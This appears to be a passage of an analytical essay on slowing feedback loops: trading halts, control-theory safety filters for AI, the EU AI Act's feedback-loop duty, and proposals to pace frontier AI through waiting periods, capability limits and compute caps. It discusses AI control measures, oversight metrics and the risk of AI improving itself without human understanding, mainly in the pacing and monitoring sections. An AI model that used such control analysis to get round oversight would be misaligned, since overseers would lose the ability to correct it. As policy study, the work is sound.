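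A halt may also speed up the selling it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being locked in, which moves the price closer to the trigger and gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. The rule strengthens the feedback loop just before interrupting it. Subrahmanyam (1994) described the mechanism with a theoretical model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues later used another model and found that a halt rule makes a price near the trigger more likely to reach it.

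China's stock market circuit breaker may have sped up the selling it was meant to slow in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The rule closed the market on 4 January, the day it took effect, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended it after four trading days. Because the triggers were only two percentage points apart, traders had a strong reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the market closed for the day. But Chinese shares were already under pressure, so it is unclear how much of the fall the rule caused.

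The results of more careful measurements differ. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied shares in Taiwan, where each share had a daily maximum and minimum price. They found that prices sped up as they neared the maximum, but found only weak evidence of this near the minimum. An industry group that reviewed the US halts of March 2020 found no clear magnet effect. The effect therefore seems to depend on the design of the halt, and the wider spacing of the US triggers may weaken it.

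A chatbot's users gain nothing by submitting ratings faster before a company stops training on them. AI developers who expected a limit on training would have more reason to rush, because a model finished before the limit took effect might be exempt.

### Safety filters

A trading halt stops all traders, including those whose orders would have steadied the market. Control engineers have a more selective tool, the safety filter, which blocks a controller's commands only if they would make later harm unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, explain that an action can be harmless in itself but lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a failure.

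Their example is a self-driving car approaching stopped traffic. At 30 metres a second, a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If the brakes respond half a second late, it needs 90. A filter would let the driving program control the car until the remaining distance approached 90 metres, then brake regardless of the program's commands. Engineers can calculate this distance from the car's physics before any accident happens.

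Some filters use a precomputed function that grades each state by whether the system can still stay safe from there. Others simulate the consequences of each action when it is proposed. When people are involved, engineers often treat them as opponents who might do the worst thing within stated limits. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, the limits are on the other aircraft's thrust and angle. Pessimistic limits make a system safe but overly cautious. If the car's filter assumed a wet road and half the braking force, it would intervene at 150 metres even in dry weather, not counting any delay.

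Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend such filters to conversations. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to fetch a bowl is harmless, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that anticipated this would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Bajcsy and Fisac think a filter must find a safe alternative as well as detect the danger.

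A safety filter needs a model of how people respond, and the available models are much better for some harms than for others. A filter could plausibly predict that a payment will empty an account, but it could not yet predict when a user is about to become too sure of a delusion to recover. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that language models trained on human behaviour can supply better predictions, and describe the right degree of pessimism as an open problem.

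Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) write in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that predictive filters already protect some AI systems, but that control theory relies on explicit equations most AI systems lack. Simpler safeguards restrict an AI, or replace it with a conventional system, when it crosses a safety threshold. These suit more kinds of AI but give up some capability. For example, a company might return to an older chatbot when the current one's flattery passes a set level.

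Limits on how fast a system may change a setting can also slow corrections, as the top speed of an aircraft's actuators does. Engineers can avoid this by making the limit one-sided, with slow steps towards danger and fast steps away from it. That works only if they know which direction is dangerous, and it doesn't suit a pilot in an oscillation, who needs to move the controls quickly both ways.

### A legal duty to deal with feedback loops

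Under Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

The high-risk category includes systems for hiring and judging people's creditworthiness. A hiring program that retrains on the performance of the people it recommended gets no data on how the rejected candidates would have done, so retraining can reinforce its early mistakes. The developer could reduce the problem by having employers interview a random sample of the candidates the program ranked low. Their results would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the program's own selections.

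Many loops between people and AI fall outside the article. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, and a conversation can reinforce a belief without changing the model's parameters. A developer that retrains offline and releases numbered versions might argue that no version continues to learn. The article concerns biased outputs, so it may not cover a loop that amplifies something else, such as trading speed.

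The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The Act allows the EU to add systems to the high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues note that it is unclear what information would lead it to do so, though they think open-ended standards can suit complex systems better than detailed rules.

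### Waiting before AI helps build its successor

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced two delays at Anthropic, the AI company he heads. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This was mainly to improve its models' security and their alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what developers intend. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

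Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He hopes to prevent full recursive self-improvement ("full RSI"), in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during those six weeks, and the delay happens once. A wait after every new model adds up:

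| Wait after each model | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

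#### What 14 days do to the loop

A waiting period lengthens the loop delay and leaves the gain alone. In Burtsev's model of AI research, progress feeds on itself when R is above one, and a small lead in capability can grow no faster than

ln R/τ

where τ is the length of a development cycle. With an R of 1.2 and a half-year cycle, this limit is 0.365 a year, so a lead takes at least 1.90 years to double. Adding 14 days to the cycle lowers the limit by about 7%, to 0.339, and doubling takes at least 2.05 years. R is still 1.2, so the loop still amplifies itself.

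The 7% figure applies when research is so fast that only the cycle limits it. At the pace Burtsev assumes for today, the same wait would slow the growth of a lead by less than half a percent, because the research itself takes most of the time.

A fixed wait has more effect as cycles get shorter. The percentages below show how far the growth limit falls and hold for any R above one.

| Development cycle | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
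|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 months | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 weeks | 50% | 81% | 87% |

If AI shrank the rest of the cycle to almost nothing, a lead would still take at least 53 days to double with a 14-day wait and an R of 1.2. A waiting period therefore does little to slow the loop today, but it could significantly slow the fast loop that people fear most.

Whether a wait limits growth depends on which upgrades it covers. Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier. If small upgrades could go straight into research, they would form a fast route beside the slow one, like prompt neutrons beside delayed ones. If the fast route had an R above one by itself, the wait would no longer limit growth.

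The six-week delay does little to slow correction, because it bars a new model only from capabilities research. Safety researchers can use the model from the first day to look for faults in itself and in older models. The delay is also meant to give security and alignment work time to catch up. Freezing all use of new models would remove this advantage.

#### Rivals who do not wait

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. One signatory added that a slowdown would work only if it were international, and that implementing one badly could make things worse.

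A company also gains less by waiting if its rivals' work feeds into its own. For example, the three laboratories that each have an R of 0.7 alone form a network with an R of 1.1. Adding 14 days to a half-year cycle lowers the network's growth limit by 7% if all three laboratories do it, but by about 2.5% if only one does.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The objection about rivals is fairly weak against the 14-day wait, which adds about four weeks of delay a year at two models a year. It is stronger against a 60- to 90-day wait. If only US companies observed that longer wait, the resulting delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up a large part of their lead over China.

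Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on China and safety talks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race permitted. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

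Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, which nobody knows. If it takes years, two weeks per model is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland views the experiment more favourably and sees some value in practising a technique that companies may later need on a larger scale.

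### Limits on how capable AI becomes

A waiting period limits only speed, so it cannot prevent a change that happens once AI reaches a certain level of capability. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on capability itself. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The limits would change over time.

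Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point as long as nobody has fixed the levels or the evidence a company would need to pass them. A limit that moves whenever a company reaches it would not restrain the company, just as a stop condition does little if the company can rewrite it after triggering it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring the level by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing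 power more efficiently. Perplexity reflects those gains, which a cap on chips would miss.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), supports shared measures but doubts that perplexity can be the basis for a limit. He points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave well. He warns that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better ways to train models. As an example of how much reinforcement learning can add, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity, but scored 127 and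 149 on a measure of capability.

We partly know the size of this gap for models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that these models' scores rise 52% as fast at constant perplexity as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the result holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might not hold, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap left out. Kaplan's objection is therefore a reason not to make perplexity the only limit, but a measure that removed even a third of the growth would do more than a 14-day wait does today.

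#### Capping the computing power for research

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models at capability thresholds. In Burtsev's model, a shortage of experiments lowers R, which a waiting period cannot do. Whether a cap would bring R below one depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which is unsettled.

A cap also needs a definition of research that raises capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some work, so that companies can spend their remaining computing power on safety and the public can still use the models. But every exemption gives companies a reason to relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless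 projects as capabilities research than miss projects that speed up progress. They would also ignore work that uses little computing power.

Outsiders would need data from inside the companies to check whether they follow any of these rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own first figures and plans to let independent evaluators monitor them. The figures on computing power could show whether a company stays under a cap, and the evaluators could check whether it keeps to a waiting period. These data would not be enough to estimate R, which also depends on how quickly research gets harder.
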